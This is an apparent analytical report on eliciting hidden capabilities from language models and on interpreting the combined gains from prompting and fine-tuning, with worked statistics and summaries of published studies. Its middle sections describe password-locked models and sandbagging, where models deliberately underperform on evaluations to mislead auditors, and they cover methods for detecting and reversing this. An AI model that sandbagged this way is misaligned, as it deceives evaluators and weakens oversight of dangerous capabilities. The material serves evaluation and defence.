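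The case for widening starts with the large gains that developers of new training methods report. These gains do improve what a user gets from one attempt, but as the table shows, they are compatible with both views. Long tasks provide a stronger argument. If a task has ten steps and the model has a 30% chance of completing each one, it completes all ten about six times in a million. If practice on shorter tasks raised that chance to 90% per step, the model would finish the whole task 35% of the time. The model could sometimes complete each step before training, but no evaluator would have seen it finish the task in a realistic number of attempts. Whether to call this a new ability is partly a matter of definition, but the change would matter to an attacker.

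The evidence so far supports the narrower view for small mathematics models, but it is weak for current large models, whose developers use far more reinforcement learning. One version that Wang and Heckel compared was trained on only about 1,200 problems, while Reflection's training of Beam involved over 100 million attempts.

### Password-locked models

Researchers can rarely check whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it, because they don't know what the starting model could do. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by building password-locked models, in which they knew the ability was present. They trained each model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They measured the full ability with the password, then fine-tuned the model without using the password and measured how much of that ability came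 back.

The main experiments covered programming, mathematics, general-knowledge questions and explanations of errors in code. On the tasks that require long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The general-knowledge test needed a few hundred demonstrations. One likely reason is that a worked solution contains much more information than the letter of the correct option, which provides at most 2 bits when there are four choices. Demonstrations in one subject often restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

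The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the models did better than Llama 7B but stayed below their own full ability, however many answers were used. An evaluator who fine-tunes a new model on an older model's answers could therefore underestimate the new model. Greenblatt and colleagues raise this concern about Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

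Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but it was less reliable. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems, trained on the 64 best solutions, and repeated the cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and error explanation when the locked model's initial visible performance was good enough. In mathematics, a model that imitated a very weak one produced too few correct solutions to learn from. Models trained to output random text made no useful progress either. Adding a few demonstrations of middling quality helped because the model then had some successes to learn from during reinforcement learning.

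These experiments show that fine-tuning can recover a hidden ability from very little data, but they may make recovery look easier than it usually is. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained each model to perform the task well when it saw the password, so the strong behaviour was probably easier to elicit than a naturally latent ability would be. They had also added the lock by fine-tuning a finished model. When they trained tiny models with the lock from the start, unlocking took two to four times as much data. They consider their results more informative about deliberate underperformance than about ordinary failures of elicitation.

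### Models that underperform deliberately

A developer could train a model to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on an evaluation, in order to mislead an auditor. A model could also come to sandbag because of its own learned goals.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed under certain conditions. The other three did not sandbag, though some had odd behaviors that might look suspicious. A second team tried to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the first team had trained any of them.

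Without fine-tuning, the second team classified only one of the five models correctly. Prompting helped little, because some prompts raised the honest models' scores as much as the underperformers', and even irrelevant text such as Bible verses could have this effect. With fine-tuning, the team classified two correctly. Its best method, training a model on a single correct demonstration of the task, brought out the full hidden performance of both underperforming models, although the researchers ran the decisive test on one of them only after the game.

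The demonstration also raised some scores by more than the hidden amount, as these examples show.

| Model and task | Points hidden | Points gained from one demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Underperforming model, capture-the-flag challenges | 13 | 35 |
| Honest model, graduate-level science | 0 | 10 |
| Honest reference model, part of a reasoning test | 0 | 10 |

The size of the gain doesn't measure how much a model was hiding. The capture-the-flag model gained 35 points, 22 of them beyond what the password had unlocked. The demonstration may have taught the model to use its tools better, or revealed an ability that the password did not bring out.

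A large gain from one example also does not always mean that the ability was latent. One demonstration brought most models close to 100% at noughts and crosses against a program that always replied in the same way. They could win by repeating the demonstrated moves, so the example may have given them the solution.

Other kinds of training worked less well. Demonstrations from a different task helped with the model that underperformed broadly, but not with the one that underperformed selectively. Anti-refusal training recovered no lost performance from either. This supports Redwood Research's warning that sandbagging might survive helpful-only training. Taylor and colleagues recommend training on the task itself as a precaution, but add that capabilities could be harder to elicit from models that underperform because of their own goals than from password-locked ones.

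In November 2026, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* described a method that involves no training. The researchers ran the same model with honest instructions and with instructions to underperform, and compared the activity of its attention heads, the components that pass information between different parts of the text. When the model was told to underperform, heads that normally worked in groups became less connected to one another. The researchers switched off a small share of the heads that had changed the most.

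Switching off selected attention heads recovered some of the suppressed accuracy on general-knowledge questions in all four models tested, and recovered more than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads. Accuracy under honest instructions fell by at most 1.25 points. The recovered ability must already have been in the weights, because the method gives the model no examples to learn from. With fine-tuning, an evaluator can't rule out that the model learned the ability from the training examples.

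The method requires access to the model's internal states, which outside evaluators seldom get. The evaluator must also be able to produce both honest and underperforming behaviour to compare them. This is easy when an instruction causes the underperformance, but if a model underperformed for unknown reasons, the evaluator might have no honest behaviour to use for comparison. The amount of accuracy recovered also varied considerably between models, so a small gain would not show that little ability was hidden.

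### The argument that an attacker can teach too

One could object that the distinction is irrelevant to risk, because an attacker with the weights can teach the model whatever it lacks, and the harm would be the same whether the ability was latent or new. Like the earlier objection that only the maximum score matters, this is largely correct for an open-weight model and a well-resourced attacker.

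The distinction matters more for a hosted model, because users who can't change the weights can't add a missing ability by training but might find a prompt that brings out a latent one. Evidence that fine-tuning revealed an ability rather than taught it should therefore make the company less confident in low scores from prompting alone. This evidence doesn't prove that an effective prompt exists, because training may bring out abilities that no practical prompt can. Sandbagging is also a concern, since a model could start using a hidden ability after release without an attacker having to train it.

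Even when a model's weights are open, the resources needed for training affect who can do it. Donoway and colleagues argue that actors with limited resources may be able to bring out a latent ability, while teaching a new one requires more information. In the example with 100 concepts, it would take about 520 random examples on average to cover them all. In biology, correct examples may be the hardest part to obtain. A group that can write hundreds of expert answers about a restricted laboratory method already has much of the expertise it wants from the model. If an evaluator trains on such answers, the score may overstate what a novice could achieve, as with a translation test that includes a dictionary in the prompt.

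This reply is weaker for cyber capability, because an attacker can use reinforcement learning on capture-the-flag challenges without expert answers, as long as the model sometimes succeeds. The difference in cost also shrinks once anyone shares the tuned weights.

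## How to interpret gains that do not add up

In the running example, the optimised prompt alone adds 25 points and fine-tuning alone adds 30, but together they add only 40. How an evaluator should read the joint score of 60% depends on what caused this interaction of −15 points. If the tuned model has stopped following the prompt, a different prompt might raise the score well above 60%, but there is less reason to expect a higher score if both methods corrected the same mistakes.

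### Why gains overlap

Prompting and fine-tuning often fix the same failure. For example, a prompt and a set of training examples may each get a model to judge every statement in a virology question separately. Whichever method the evaluator applies second then adds little.

*Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025) calls the effects of prompting and fine-tuning on a chemistry model "partially overlapping" and finds diminishing returns from each when the other is already well optimised. Confusingly, it also says the two work "synergistically". A combination can beat either method alone and still have a negative interaction, as in the running example, where the combination scores 60% and the methods alone score 45% and 50%. Diminishing returns also don't prove that the two methods fix the same failure.

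Gains may not add up because the test has a ceiling. If a model starts at 60% and each method alone takes it to 90%, the separate gains sum to 60 points, but only 40 are available. The combined gain must therefore be at least 20 points less than the sum, however different the methods are. The real ceiling can be below 100% if some questions have wrong answer keys or depend on a picture the model never receives. Harder questions with checked answers would leave room to measure the full effect of both methods.

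Fine-tuning can also change how the model responds to a long prompt. The tuned model may no longer need the prompt because it already works the way the prompt describes. Or it may ignore the prompt because it was fine-tuned only on short, plain instructions and learned to answer in one fixed way. The scores look the same in both cases, but a model that ignores a useful prompt probably has ability that the fourth cell doesn't capture.

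To find out which has happened, the evaluator can add an instruction that has an obvious effect but is unrelated to the subject, such as numbering every step. If the starting model follows it and the tuned model doesn't, training has made the model worse at following instructions. If both follow it, the evaluator can check whether the tuned model's answers to the default prompt already follow the advice in the optimised prompt. The evaluator can also remove components of the prompt to see which ones still matter after fine-tuning, as the chemistry study did.

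### Why a combination can add more than the sum

A positive interaction appears when one method makes the other usable. A prompt with a twelve-step troubleshooting procedure may not help a model that can't keep track of the steps past the fourth. If training fixes that, the same prompt starts to help. Similarly, instructions for using a scanning tool are useless to a model that can't write a valid tool call.

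The same thing happens when success takes several steps and each method improves a different one. Suppose a model writes readable answers half the time and 40% of those are correct, and that the prompt fixes the format while training doubles the accuracy.

| | Starting weights | Tuned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 50% × 40% = 20% | 50% × 80% = 40% |
| Optimised prompt | 100% × 40% = 40% | 100% × 80% = 80% |

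Each method alone adds 20 points and the combination adds 60, so the interaction is +20 points. This surplus arises because the score is a product, even though the methods don't influence each other.

Longer chains have larger surpluses. *Structural limits of single-barrier reform in algorithmic recourse* simulates a person who must get past 11 barriers to have an automated decision corrected. In one version of the model, the chance of success starts at 3.2%. The best reform of a single layer of barriers raises it to 4.5%, while coordinated removal of barriers raises it to 96.8%. The simulated barriers are assumed, but the same arithmetic applies to a cyber attack with many stages. If a better prompt and fine-tuning each leave a model at 0% on a cyber range when used alone, the combination could still succeed.

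An optimised prompt can also improve the training data. A plain prompt may yield too few correct answers to train on, as Soylu and colleagues found with Llama 2. Suppose the evaluator trains one set of weights on answers from the default prompt and a second set on answers from the optimised prompt, but uses the second set only in the fourth cell. The joint score will then include the benefit of better data. To check, the evaluator can run the default prompt on the second set of weights. If the score stays high, the surplus came from the data, and the optimised prompt may add little at test time.

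### What the individual questions show

Very different results on individual questions can produce the same four scores. The table below gives two invented sets of results for a 200-question test. In both, the model answers 40 questions correctly at the start, 90 with the optimised prompt, 100 with fine-tuning and 120 with both. It still answers the original 40 correctly in the other three conditions. The rows group the remaining 160 questions by the conditions in which the model solves them.

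| Conditions that solve the question | Effect on the interaction | Shared fix | Prompt ignored after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each method alone, and the combination | −1 | 30 | 10 |
| Prompt alone, and the combination | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Fine-tuning alone, and the combination | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Prompt alone, but not the combination | −1 | 0 | 20 |
| Only the combination | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 80 | 60 |

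The interaction is −30 questions (−15 points) in both columns. In the shared-fix column, all of it comes from questions that either method alone can solve. In the other column, the model fails again after training on 20 questions that the prompt had solved. In that column, an attacker who kept both sets of weights and could recognise a correct answer would solve 140 of the 200 questions (70%) by trying both, ten points more than the fourth cell.

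The row for questions that only the combination solves has a counterpart in medicine. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) discusses people who would develop a disease if exposed to two causes together but not to either one alone. Medical researchers can only infer that such people exist, because no one can be observed under all four exposure conditions, but an evaluator can check for such questions directly by giving the model the same question in all four cells.

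To separate a shared fix from a ceiling, the evaluator needs to know how much overlap would occur by chance. Suppose the starting model fails m questions, all of them answerable, and the prompt newly solves a of them and fine-tuning newly solves b. If the two methods have nothing in common, the expected number that both solve is

a × b / m

Suppose a model starts with 60 correct answers on a 100-question test, and prompting and fine-tuning each solve 30 of the remaining 40. The expected overlap is 30 × 30 / 40, or about 22 questions. If the observed overlap is 22 and the combination scores 98%, the test's ceiling explains why the gains do not add up. If both methods solve the same 30 questions and the combination stays at 90%, they probably fix the same problem, because ten questions remain that neither can solve.

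In the running example, chance alone would give an overlap of 50 × 60 / 160, or about 19 questions, so the shared-fix column has only 11 more than expected. This calculation assumes that all 160 questions can be solved. If 80 of them were faulty, only 80 could be solved, and the two methods would have to overlap on at least 30. The evaluator therefore has to examine the questions that went unsolved in every condition, either by asking experts to check them or by finding out whether any other model gets them right.

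Some questions are also easier than others, and almost any improvement will solve the easy ones first. This pushes the overlap above the chance figure even when the methods work in different ways. The evaluator can look for a shared cause by reading the wrong answers, which can show, for example, that the prompt and the training both turn unreadable answers into readable ones.

Chance alone can produce false patterns in the table. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in every cell and fails in the starting one, it has a 1 in 8 chance of succeeding in all three others. The question would then look like a shared fix. The evaluator can ask each question several times and compare success rates. Rerunning the starting model unchanged also shows how many questions it "newly solves" by luck.

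### The interaction depends on the scale

Whether two gains overlap can depend on the unit used to measure them. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate this with a 100 km drive. Increasing speed from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but the same 10 km/h increase from 60 to 70 saves only about 14.

A model's test score need not rise in proportion to its ability. Statisticians often use the odds of success, p/(1 − p), instead of the probability p. On the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the odds), the gains from two methods add up when using both multiplies the odds by the product of their separate factors. For example, if each method alone raises the score from 50% to 80%, each multiplies the odds by 4, from 1 to 4. If their gains add up on this scale, using both raises the odds to 16, which is a score of 94%.

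The table shows the joint score that would count as "no interaction" on each of three scales.

| Starting score | Score with each method alone | Gains add in points | Gains multiply the score | Gains add in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% and 80% | 110% | 128% | 94% |
| 2% | 8% and 8% | 14% | 32% | 27% |
| 20% (running example) | 45% and 50% | 75% | 113% | 77% |

If the model in the first row scores 94% with both methods, its combined gain is 16 points less than the sum of the separate gains, even though the gains add up exactly in log-odds. This overlap can occur even when neither method alone scores above 80%. If the model in the second row scores 27% with both methods, the gains again add up in log-odds, but the combined gain is 13 points more than the sum. The same 27% is a shortfall if gains are measured as ratios, because multiplying the two separate improvements would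 give 32%.

An evaluator therefore needs to name the scale when describing such a result as overlap or surplus. VanderWeele and Knol point out that when two factors both have an effect, they must interact in points, in ratios, or in both, so saying only that they interact means little more than that both have an effect.

### Which interactions survive a change of scale

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, showed that an interaction in test scores may reveal little about the mind. He imagined an experiment in which scores fall faster over time in one condition than in another. Depending on how stored information translates into correct answers, the information itself could be fading faster in that condition, equally fast in both, or more slowly. If researchers know only that more information means a higher score, they can interpret the interaction only when it is a crossover,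 in which the effect of one factor changes direction depending on the other.

In the running example, each method helps with or without the other, so the overlap isn't a crossover. The combined gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains on all three scales in the table, which is some evidence that the choice of unit doesn't fully explain the overlap. But the overlap would disappear on a scale where going from 50% to 60% takes as much extra ability as going from 20% to 45%. This could be true of a virology test if its hardest questions required knowledge that only a few specialists have. The evaluator can therefore say that the prompt adds fewer points after training, but not that it adds less ability.

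To check for a crossover, the evaluator averages each method's gain over the two settings of the other method, which gives 17.5 points for the prompt and 22.5 for fine-tuning. A crossover occurs only if half the interaction is larger than one of these averages. Here half the interaction is 7.5 points, so there is no crossover. This check agrees with the rule in *Buy three but get only two* that the smallest of the three effects in a 2 × 2 design is always uninterpretable.

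One of the iris results from Soylu and colleagues looks like a crossover. Training Mistral 7B raised its score by about 3 points with the plain prompt but lowered it by about 27 when the prompt search came first. Rescaling the scores can't turn a loss into a gain if it keeps them in the same order. The 3-point rise may be chance, since the test had only 50 flowers, but even if the true change is zero, any such scale will still show no effect with the plain prompt and a loss after the prompt search.

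### Choosing a scale for the decision

Lung cancer data used by VanderWeele and Knol show why the choice between differences and ratios matters. The risk was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had contact with asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. The combined risk is about 3 percentage points higher than adding the separate increases would predict. Smoking alone multiplies the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1, which would give a factor of about 53 together, but the actual factor is 41. A health service with a limited budget should use the percentage-point differences, which show that removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives, even though the ratios favor starting with nonsmokers' homes.

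Researchers who study mechanisms may reasonably choose a different scale. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, prefers the multiplicative scale for causes that act in successive stages and the absolute scale for public health. Rohrer and Arslan also argue in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* that the right scale depends on the decision.

Points are usually more useful to a company deciding whether to release a model, because they show how many more tasks a user could complete. Log-odds are better for comparing how strongly two methods work on models with very different starting scores. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends log-odds as the default for laboratory measurements that lie between 0 and 1, and recommends reporting results on at least two scales when the right one is uncertain.

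Log-odds have drawbacks when scores are very low, as they often are in dangerous-capability tests. They are undefined at 0%, so the evaluator can't calculate an interaction for a model that fails or refuses every question. They are also sensitive to a few answers. With 200 questions, the 2% starting score in the table represents four correct answers. If the model had happened to get six, the joint score expected without an interaction would fall from 27% to 20%.

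### Credit depends on the order of counting

Even on one agreed scale, the four scores allow two ways of dividing the joint gain.

| Order of counting | Gain from the prompt | Gain from fine-tuning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt first | 25 points | 15 points | 40 points |
| Fine-tuning first | 10 points | 30 points | 40 points |

This is only the order in which the gains are counted, so it does not change the four scores. In the iris experiment, changing the order of optimisation did change the scores.

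Epidemiologists face this problem when they divide a disease among its causes. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* describes an analysis in which smoking accounted for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and workplace dust together accounted for 51.2%. If we count smoking first, dust gets the remaining 10.0%. Dust would get a larger share if we counted it first and some cases had both causes.

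Sometimes events determine the order. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* suggests that sequential figures may be useful when health programmes arrive one after another, because each figure measures a new programme's effect given those already in place. A company that hosts a model and is considering whether to offer fine-tuning is in a similar position. Skilled customers can already optimise their prompts, so fine-tuning would add 15 points for them, compared with 30 for a customer who uses only the default prompt. An evaluator who reported only the 30 would overstate what fine-tuning adds for skilled customers, although they would still reach the higher score.

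### The Shapley average

A common way to avoid choosing an order is to average over all of them. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among the players in a game. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, recommend a version of it to economists, whose results often depend on the order in which they remove each input. With two methods, there are only two orders to average:

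Prompt: (25 + 10) / 2 = 17.5 points

Fine-tuning: (30 + 15) / 2 = 22.5 points

The shares add up to the joint gain of 40. Each share is the method's separate gain plus half the interaction, which is negative here (25 − 7.5 and 30 − 7.5), so the Shapley average splits the overlap equally between the two methods.

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions. The shares must sum to the total. Two methods with identical effects in every combination must get equal shares, and a method that never changes the score must get nothing. If the evaluator adds the scores from two tests, each method's share must equal the sum of its shares on the separate tests. These conditions sound fair, but together they give every order the same weight. If nine attackers in ten tried prompts before training, an average weighted to match would credit the prompt with 23.5 points.

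The result also depends on what the evaluator counts as a separate method. Suppose the optimised prompt consists of instructions and worked examples, and neither helps without the other. If the evaluator counts them as two methods, fine-tuning comes before the complete prompt in four of the six possible orders, and its share rises from 22.5 to 25 points even though the model hasn't changed.

Adding methods also requires many more measurements. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* suggests sampling at least 1,000 orders when there are too many to calculate them all. Sampling saves less work for an evaluator, who has to run the model to get each score. Seven methods that can each be on or off have 128 combinations, and half of those would need fine-tuned weights.

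The main objection, as with any averaged gain, is that no actual attacker gains 17.5 points from the prompt. The study of barriers to correcting automated decisions also calculates Shapley values, but treats them as a way to allocate credit and makes no causal claim. Shapley values could help a laboratory describe how two research teams contributed to a score, but they are a poor basis for choosing safeguards because the prompt's average share doesn't show what would happen if the company blocked the prompt.

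*Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects* (2012) proposes keeping the interaction as a separate term, which also avoids choosing an order. In the running example, this gives 40 = 25 + 30 − 15. Three terms are less tidy than two shares, but a reader can calculate the figures for either order from them, and can't do so from 17.5 and 22.5 alone.

### Adding and subtracting published gains

Evaluators should never add a prompt gain from one study to a fine-tuning gain from another. Even if the studies used the same model and questions, the sum is correct only if the interaction is zero. In the running example, adding the gains gives a joint score of 75%, but the true score is 60%. At low scores the error can be more dangerous, because the sum can underestimate capability. If a model starts at 2% and reaches 8% with either method alone, adding the gains gives 14%, but the combination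 could reach 27%.

Converting the gains to another unit doesn't remove the assumption. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) expresses each improvement as the increase in training compute that would have the same effect, and cautions that the figure for a combination may not equal the product of the separate figures. If one technique has the same effect as a fivefold increase in compute and another a tenfold increase, multiplying gives 50, but the true figure could be close to ten if both fix the same failure.

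Subtraction can cause a similar mistake. If the joint gain is 40 points and the prompt gain is 25, the remaining 15 points are the fine-tuning gain under the optimised prompt. The same training adds 30 points under the default prompt, so describing the 15 points as "due to fine-tuning" is misleading unless the evaluator specifies the prompt.

Some procedures optimise the prompt and the weights together, so they provide no separate gains to add or subtract. *WHALE* (2026), for example, presents a recipe for jointly optimising a model's harness and its weights. A prompt developed alongside the tuned weights may work badly on the starting weights. If it does, its score there would understate what a prompt search on those weights could achieve. To separate the gains, an evaluator also has to run each kind of optimisation alone.

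An evaluator who has tested each method alone but not the combination can narrow the possible joint scores by comparing which questions the model solved with each method. Suppose that with both methods, the model solves every question it solves with either one alone, and no others. In the running example, the joint score would then be 50% if the fine-tuned model solves everything the prompted model does, and 75% if the new questions solved with each method do not overlap. But with both methods, the model might also fail some of those questions or solve ones it cannot solve with either alone, so the evaluator still needs to test the combination.

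## Studies that varied both prompts and weights

Few published studies vary both the prompt and the weights of a language model and report a score for each combination. Only two of the studies described below do, and both used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on harmless tasks, such as answering questions from Wikipedia. A limited search of preprints found no complete comparison from 2025 or 2026 on a biological, chemical or cyber test, although several studies of cyber agents report scores for some of the combinations.

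### From 5% to 38% on METR's agent tasks

In 2024 METR published an early study of how much elicitation adds to a model's score. It used 195 tasks, including programming puzzles, server repairs and difficult science questions, and gave each agent up to 500,000 tokens per task. The main series of agents ran on versions of GPT-4, which is now long out of date. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals.

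| Weights | Prompt and scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained-only GPT-4 | Basic scaffold, with a worked demonstration in the prompt | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 after OpenAI's post-training | Basic scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| GPT-4 after OpenAI's post-training | Better prompts, more tools and a choice among eight possible actions at each step | 38% ± 6 |

METR did not run the pretrained-only model with the better scaffold, so the interaction between fine-tuning and scaffolding is unknown. If that combination had scored x%, the interaction would be (38 − x) − (30 − 5) = 13 − x points. A score of 13% would mean no interaction, and a score of 20% would mean the two gains overlap by 7 points. The pretrained-only model might also have failed to use the extra tools and stayed at 5%, which would make the interaction +8 points.

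The 5% may be too low, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained-only model and thought more work would likely improve the results. Better results would shrink the 25-point gap to the post-trained version. The later 8-point gain isn't purely from prompting, because METR chose among the eight actions using a version of GPT-4 that it had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, which roughly doubled the number of tokens the agent used.

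The rise from 30% to 38% was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to add much capability to a model already competently trained as an agent, but still expected substantial room for improvement. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which offered supervised training and probably adjusted only a small number of parameters. METR also found that two open-source agent programs did noticeably worse than its own basic scaffold on the same model, so an evaluator can easily lower a score by accident.

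### Overlap in three small models

Soylu and colleagues tested the missing kind of prompt-and-weights combination. Besides the iris task, they tested three small models on HotPotQA, whose questions each require facts from two Wikipedia articles. The model writes two search queries, one after the other, and then answers. An answer is correct if it matches the reference, ignoring details such as capitals and punctuation. Scores are the percentage of 1,500 test questions answered correctly, averaged over three runs.

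| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt, starting weights | 17.2 | 31.6 | 13.2 |
| Optimised prompt only | 33.8 | 46.9 | 33.3 |
| Tuned weights only | 22.9 | 34.8 | 12.2 |
| Both: weights, then prompt | 33.0 | 43.6 | 34.2 |
| Both: prompt, then weights, then prompt | 37.6 | 46.7 | 34.8 |
| Interaction, weights then prompt | −6.5 | −6.5 | +1.9 |
| Interaction, prompt then weights then prompt | −1.9 | −3.4 | +2.5 |

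The interactions, calculated here from the published scores, depend on which joint score goes in the fourth cell. In the weights-then-prompt procedure, Soylu and colleagues trained the model on its own correct answers to the plain prompt, just as they did for the tuned weights alone, and then searched for a prompt. In the longer procedure, they generated the training answers with the optimised prompt, so the weights differ from those in the "tuned weights only" cell and the interaction includes the benefit of better training answers. The weights-then-prompt score is therefore the closer match to a four-cell comparison, while the longer procedure's score is better evidence of what someone who holds the weights could achieve.

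In the more closely matched comparison, the gains from prompting and fine-tuning overlapped in two of the three models. Training added 5.7 points to Mistral's score under the default prompt, but with an optimised prompt the tuned weights scored 0.8 points lower than the starting weights. Training raised Llama 3's score by 3.2 points under the default prompt and lowered it by 3.3 with an optimised one. Llama 2 had no fine-tuning gain to overlap with the prompt gain, because training did not help it even under the default prompt.

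If the four cells were separate samples of questions, each interaction would have a standard error of 2 to 2.5 points, so the two values of −6.5 are probably not due to chance. None of the three interactions from the longer procedure is clearly different from zero.

Mistral's joint score was 4.6 points higher with the longer procedure than with weights then prompt. Better training answers are a more likely explanation than the additional prompt search, since two prompt searches in a row without training left Mistral at 33.8%, the same as one search. With the plain prompt, Mistral answered only about one question in six correctly, so 1,000 training questions would have supplied roughly 170 correct answers to learn from, compared with about 340 with the optimised prompt.

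The training was also fairly weak. Soylu and colleagues applied LoRA to only two kinds of component in the models' attention layers and trained the models only on their own successful outputs. Stronger training might have added much more, which could have made the overlap larger or smaller.

On school mathematics problems, the weights-then-prompt interactions were all between −1.4 and +1.5 points. Training alone had added at most 2.4 points, so the gains from training and prompting had little room to overlap. When Soylu and colleagues trained Llama 3 a second time on its own answers, its score on these problems fell from about 75% to 44%.

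Their iris results include a positive interaction that could easily mislead. Training alone lowered Llama 3's score from 48.0% to 37.3%, and a prompt search on the tuned weights then raised it to 78.7%. The interaction is about +10 points, but the optimised prompt reached 79.3% without any training. The prompt had only made up for the drop caused by training, and that drop may be noise because the test had just 50 flowers.

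Soylu and colleagues emphasise that a combined strategy scored highest in seven of the nine pairings of model and task, but the gains from prompting and fine-tuning could still overlap. They also tried three combined strategies, and the best of three noisy scores tends to overstate how well such strategies perform.

### Adding reinforcement learning to an optimised prompt

Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2026), in *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, replaced the supervised training with reinforcement learning. For the prompt they used MIPROv2, which searches over instructions and worked examples together. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on three tasks:

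- sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories
- removing private details from a request before sending it to a stronger outside model, then using the reply to write an answer
- finding the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim, over four rounds of searching.

The table gives percentage scores averaged over three random seeds, with the interactions calculated from them.

| Task and model | Neither | Prompt only | Training only | Both | Interaction |
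|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank messages, Llama | 58.4 | 59.4 | 63.7 | 63.7 | −1.0 |
| Bank messages, Qwen | 64.6 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 69.1 | +2.9 |
| Private requests, Llama | 76.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 86.5 | −5.1 |
| Private requests, Qwen | 78.3 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 81.1 | −2.0 |
| Claim checking, Llama | 59.5 | 63.4 | 60.2 | 68.3 | +4.2 |
| Claim checking, Qwen | 60.6 | 69.3 | 71.0 | 71.5 | −8.2 |
| Average | 66.3 | 70.0 | 71.2 | 73.4 | −1.5 |

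Ziems and colleagues report that the combination improved on the post-trained model (here, the model as its developer released it) by 11% and on prompt optimisation alone by 5%. These are relative improvements, equivalent to 7.1 and 3.4 percentage points. Training alone averaged 71.2%, so the combination beat it by 2.2 points, or 3% in relative terms.

The interaction averaged −1.5 but varied widely in both directions, particularly in claim checking. For Qwen, reinforcement learning added 10.4 points alone but only 2.2 with the optimised prompt. For Llama, it added 0.7 points alone and 4.9 with the optimised prompt.

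Ziems and colleagues suggest that a better prompt makes early attempts more successful, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to learn from. This explanation fits Llama's result. The weights in the "both" column were trained under the optimised prompt, as in the earlier study's longer procedure, so Llama's surplus may come partly from better training.

The claim-checking transcripts also show how overlap can arise. In one example, the model with neither improvement searched for a complete sentence and found none of the three relevant articles. With the optimised prompt, it searched for a few keywords and found two. After reinforcement learning, it searched for a more specific string of keywords and found all three. Both methods had stopped the model from searching for full sentences. Ziems and colleagues chose their examples from cases where reinforcement learning did best, so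 the examples don't show how common this overlap was.

Several of these interactions may be noise. The scores for private requests with Llama varied between seeds by about 5 points in two of the four cells, as much as the interaction. Qwen's −8.2 interaction in claim checking is more convincing because its four scores each varied by at most 1.5 points, although the test had only 500 claims.

An average reinforcement learning run took 18.7 hours on two processors, while a prompt search took 1.4 hours on one. Training therefore used about 27 times as much processor time, and it raised scores by 4.9 points compared with 3.7 for the prompt search. The training had not reached its limit, however. In a later experiment with another version of the training method and more tuning, Ziems and colleagues raised Qwen's claim-checking score to 75.3% without prompt optimisation, compared with the 71.5%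 they had obtained by combining the two methods.

### Prompt optimisation as a rival to training

Some studies compare the two methods without testing them in combination. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with a prompt optimiser, also called GEPA, which is one of the two in which Hu and Tang later found inflated selection scores. GEPA has a language model read records of earlier attempts, work out what went wrong and rewrite the instructions. The search is less likely to get stuck because GEPA keeps prompts that do best on at least one question, instead of always revising the prompt with the best average score.

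The following averages for Qwen3 8B come from held-out questions on six tasks, including mathematics, instruction-following and search.

| Method | Average score | Average number of attempts used |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt, starting weights | 45.2% | none |
| MIPROv2 (prompt only) | 47.8% | not given in this comparison |
| Reinforcement learning (weights only) | 48.9% | 24,000 |
| GEPA (prompt only) | 54.9% | 3,936 |

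GEPA beat reinforcement learning on five of the six tasks. The exception was AIME-2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, where reinforcement learning scored 38% and GEPA scored 32%. The main results don't include a model with both GEPA's prompts and the weights trained by reinforcement learning, so it's unclear from them whether the gains overlap. If the gains added up exactly, such a model would average 54.9 + 48.9 − 45.2, or about 58.6%.

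One prompt optimiser finished below reinforcement learning and the other well above it, so the table doesn't show which method is stronger. GEPA also had more information to learn from, because its feedback could include error messages and explanations of failed criteria, whereas the reinforcement learning method received only a score. Agrawal and colleagues used LoRA for most of the training but report a similar result when they trained all the weights.

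The ranking of prompt optimization and reinforcement learning can reverse even with the same model and source of questions. On claim checking with Qwen3 8B, Agrawal and colleagues found the prompt optimizer MIPROv2 well ahead of reinforcement learning, at 47.3% against 38.7%. Ziems and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the first study, found reinforcement learning slightly ahead, at 71.0% against 69.3%. The studies clearly set up the task differently, since the model scored 35.3% in the first and 60.6% in the second before either method was applied.

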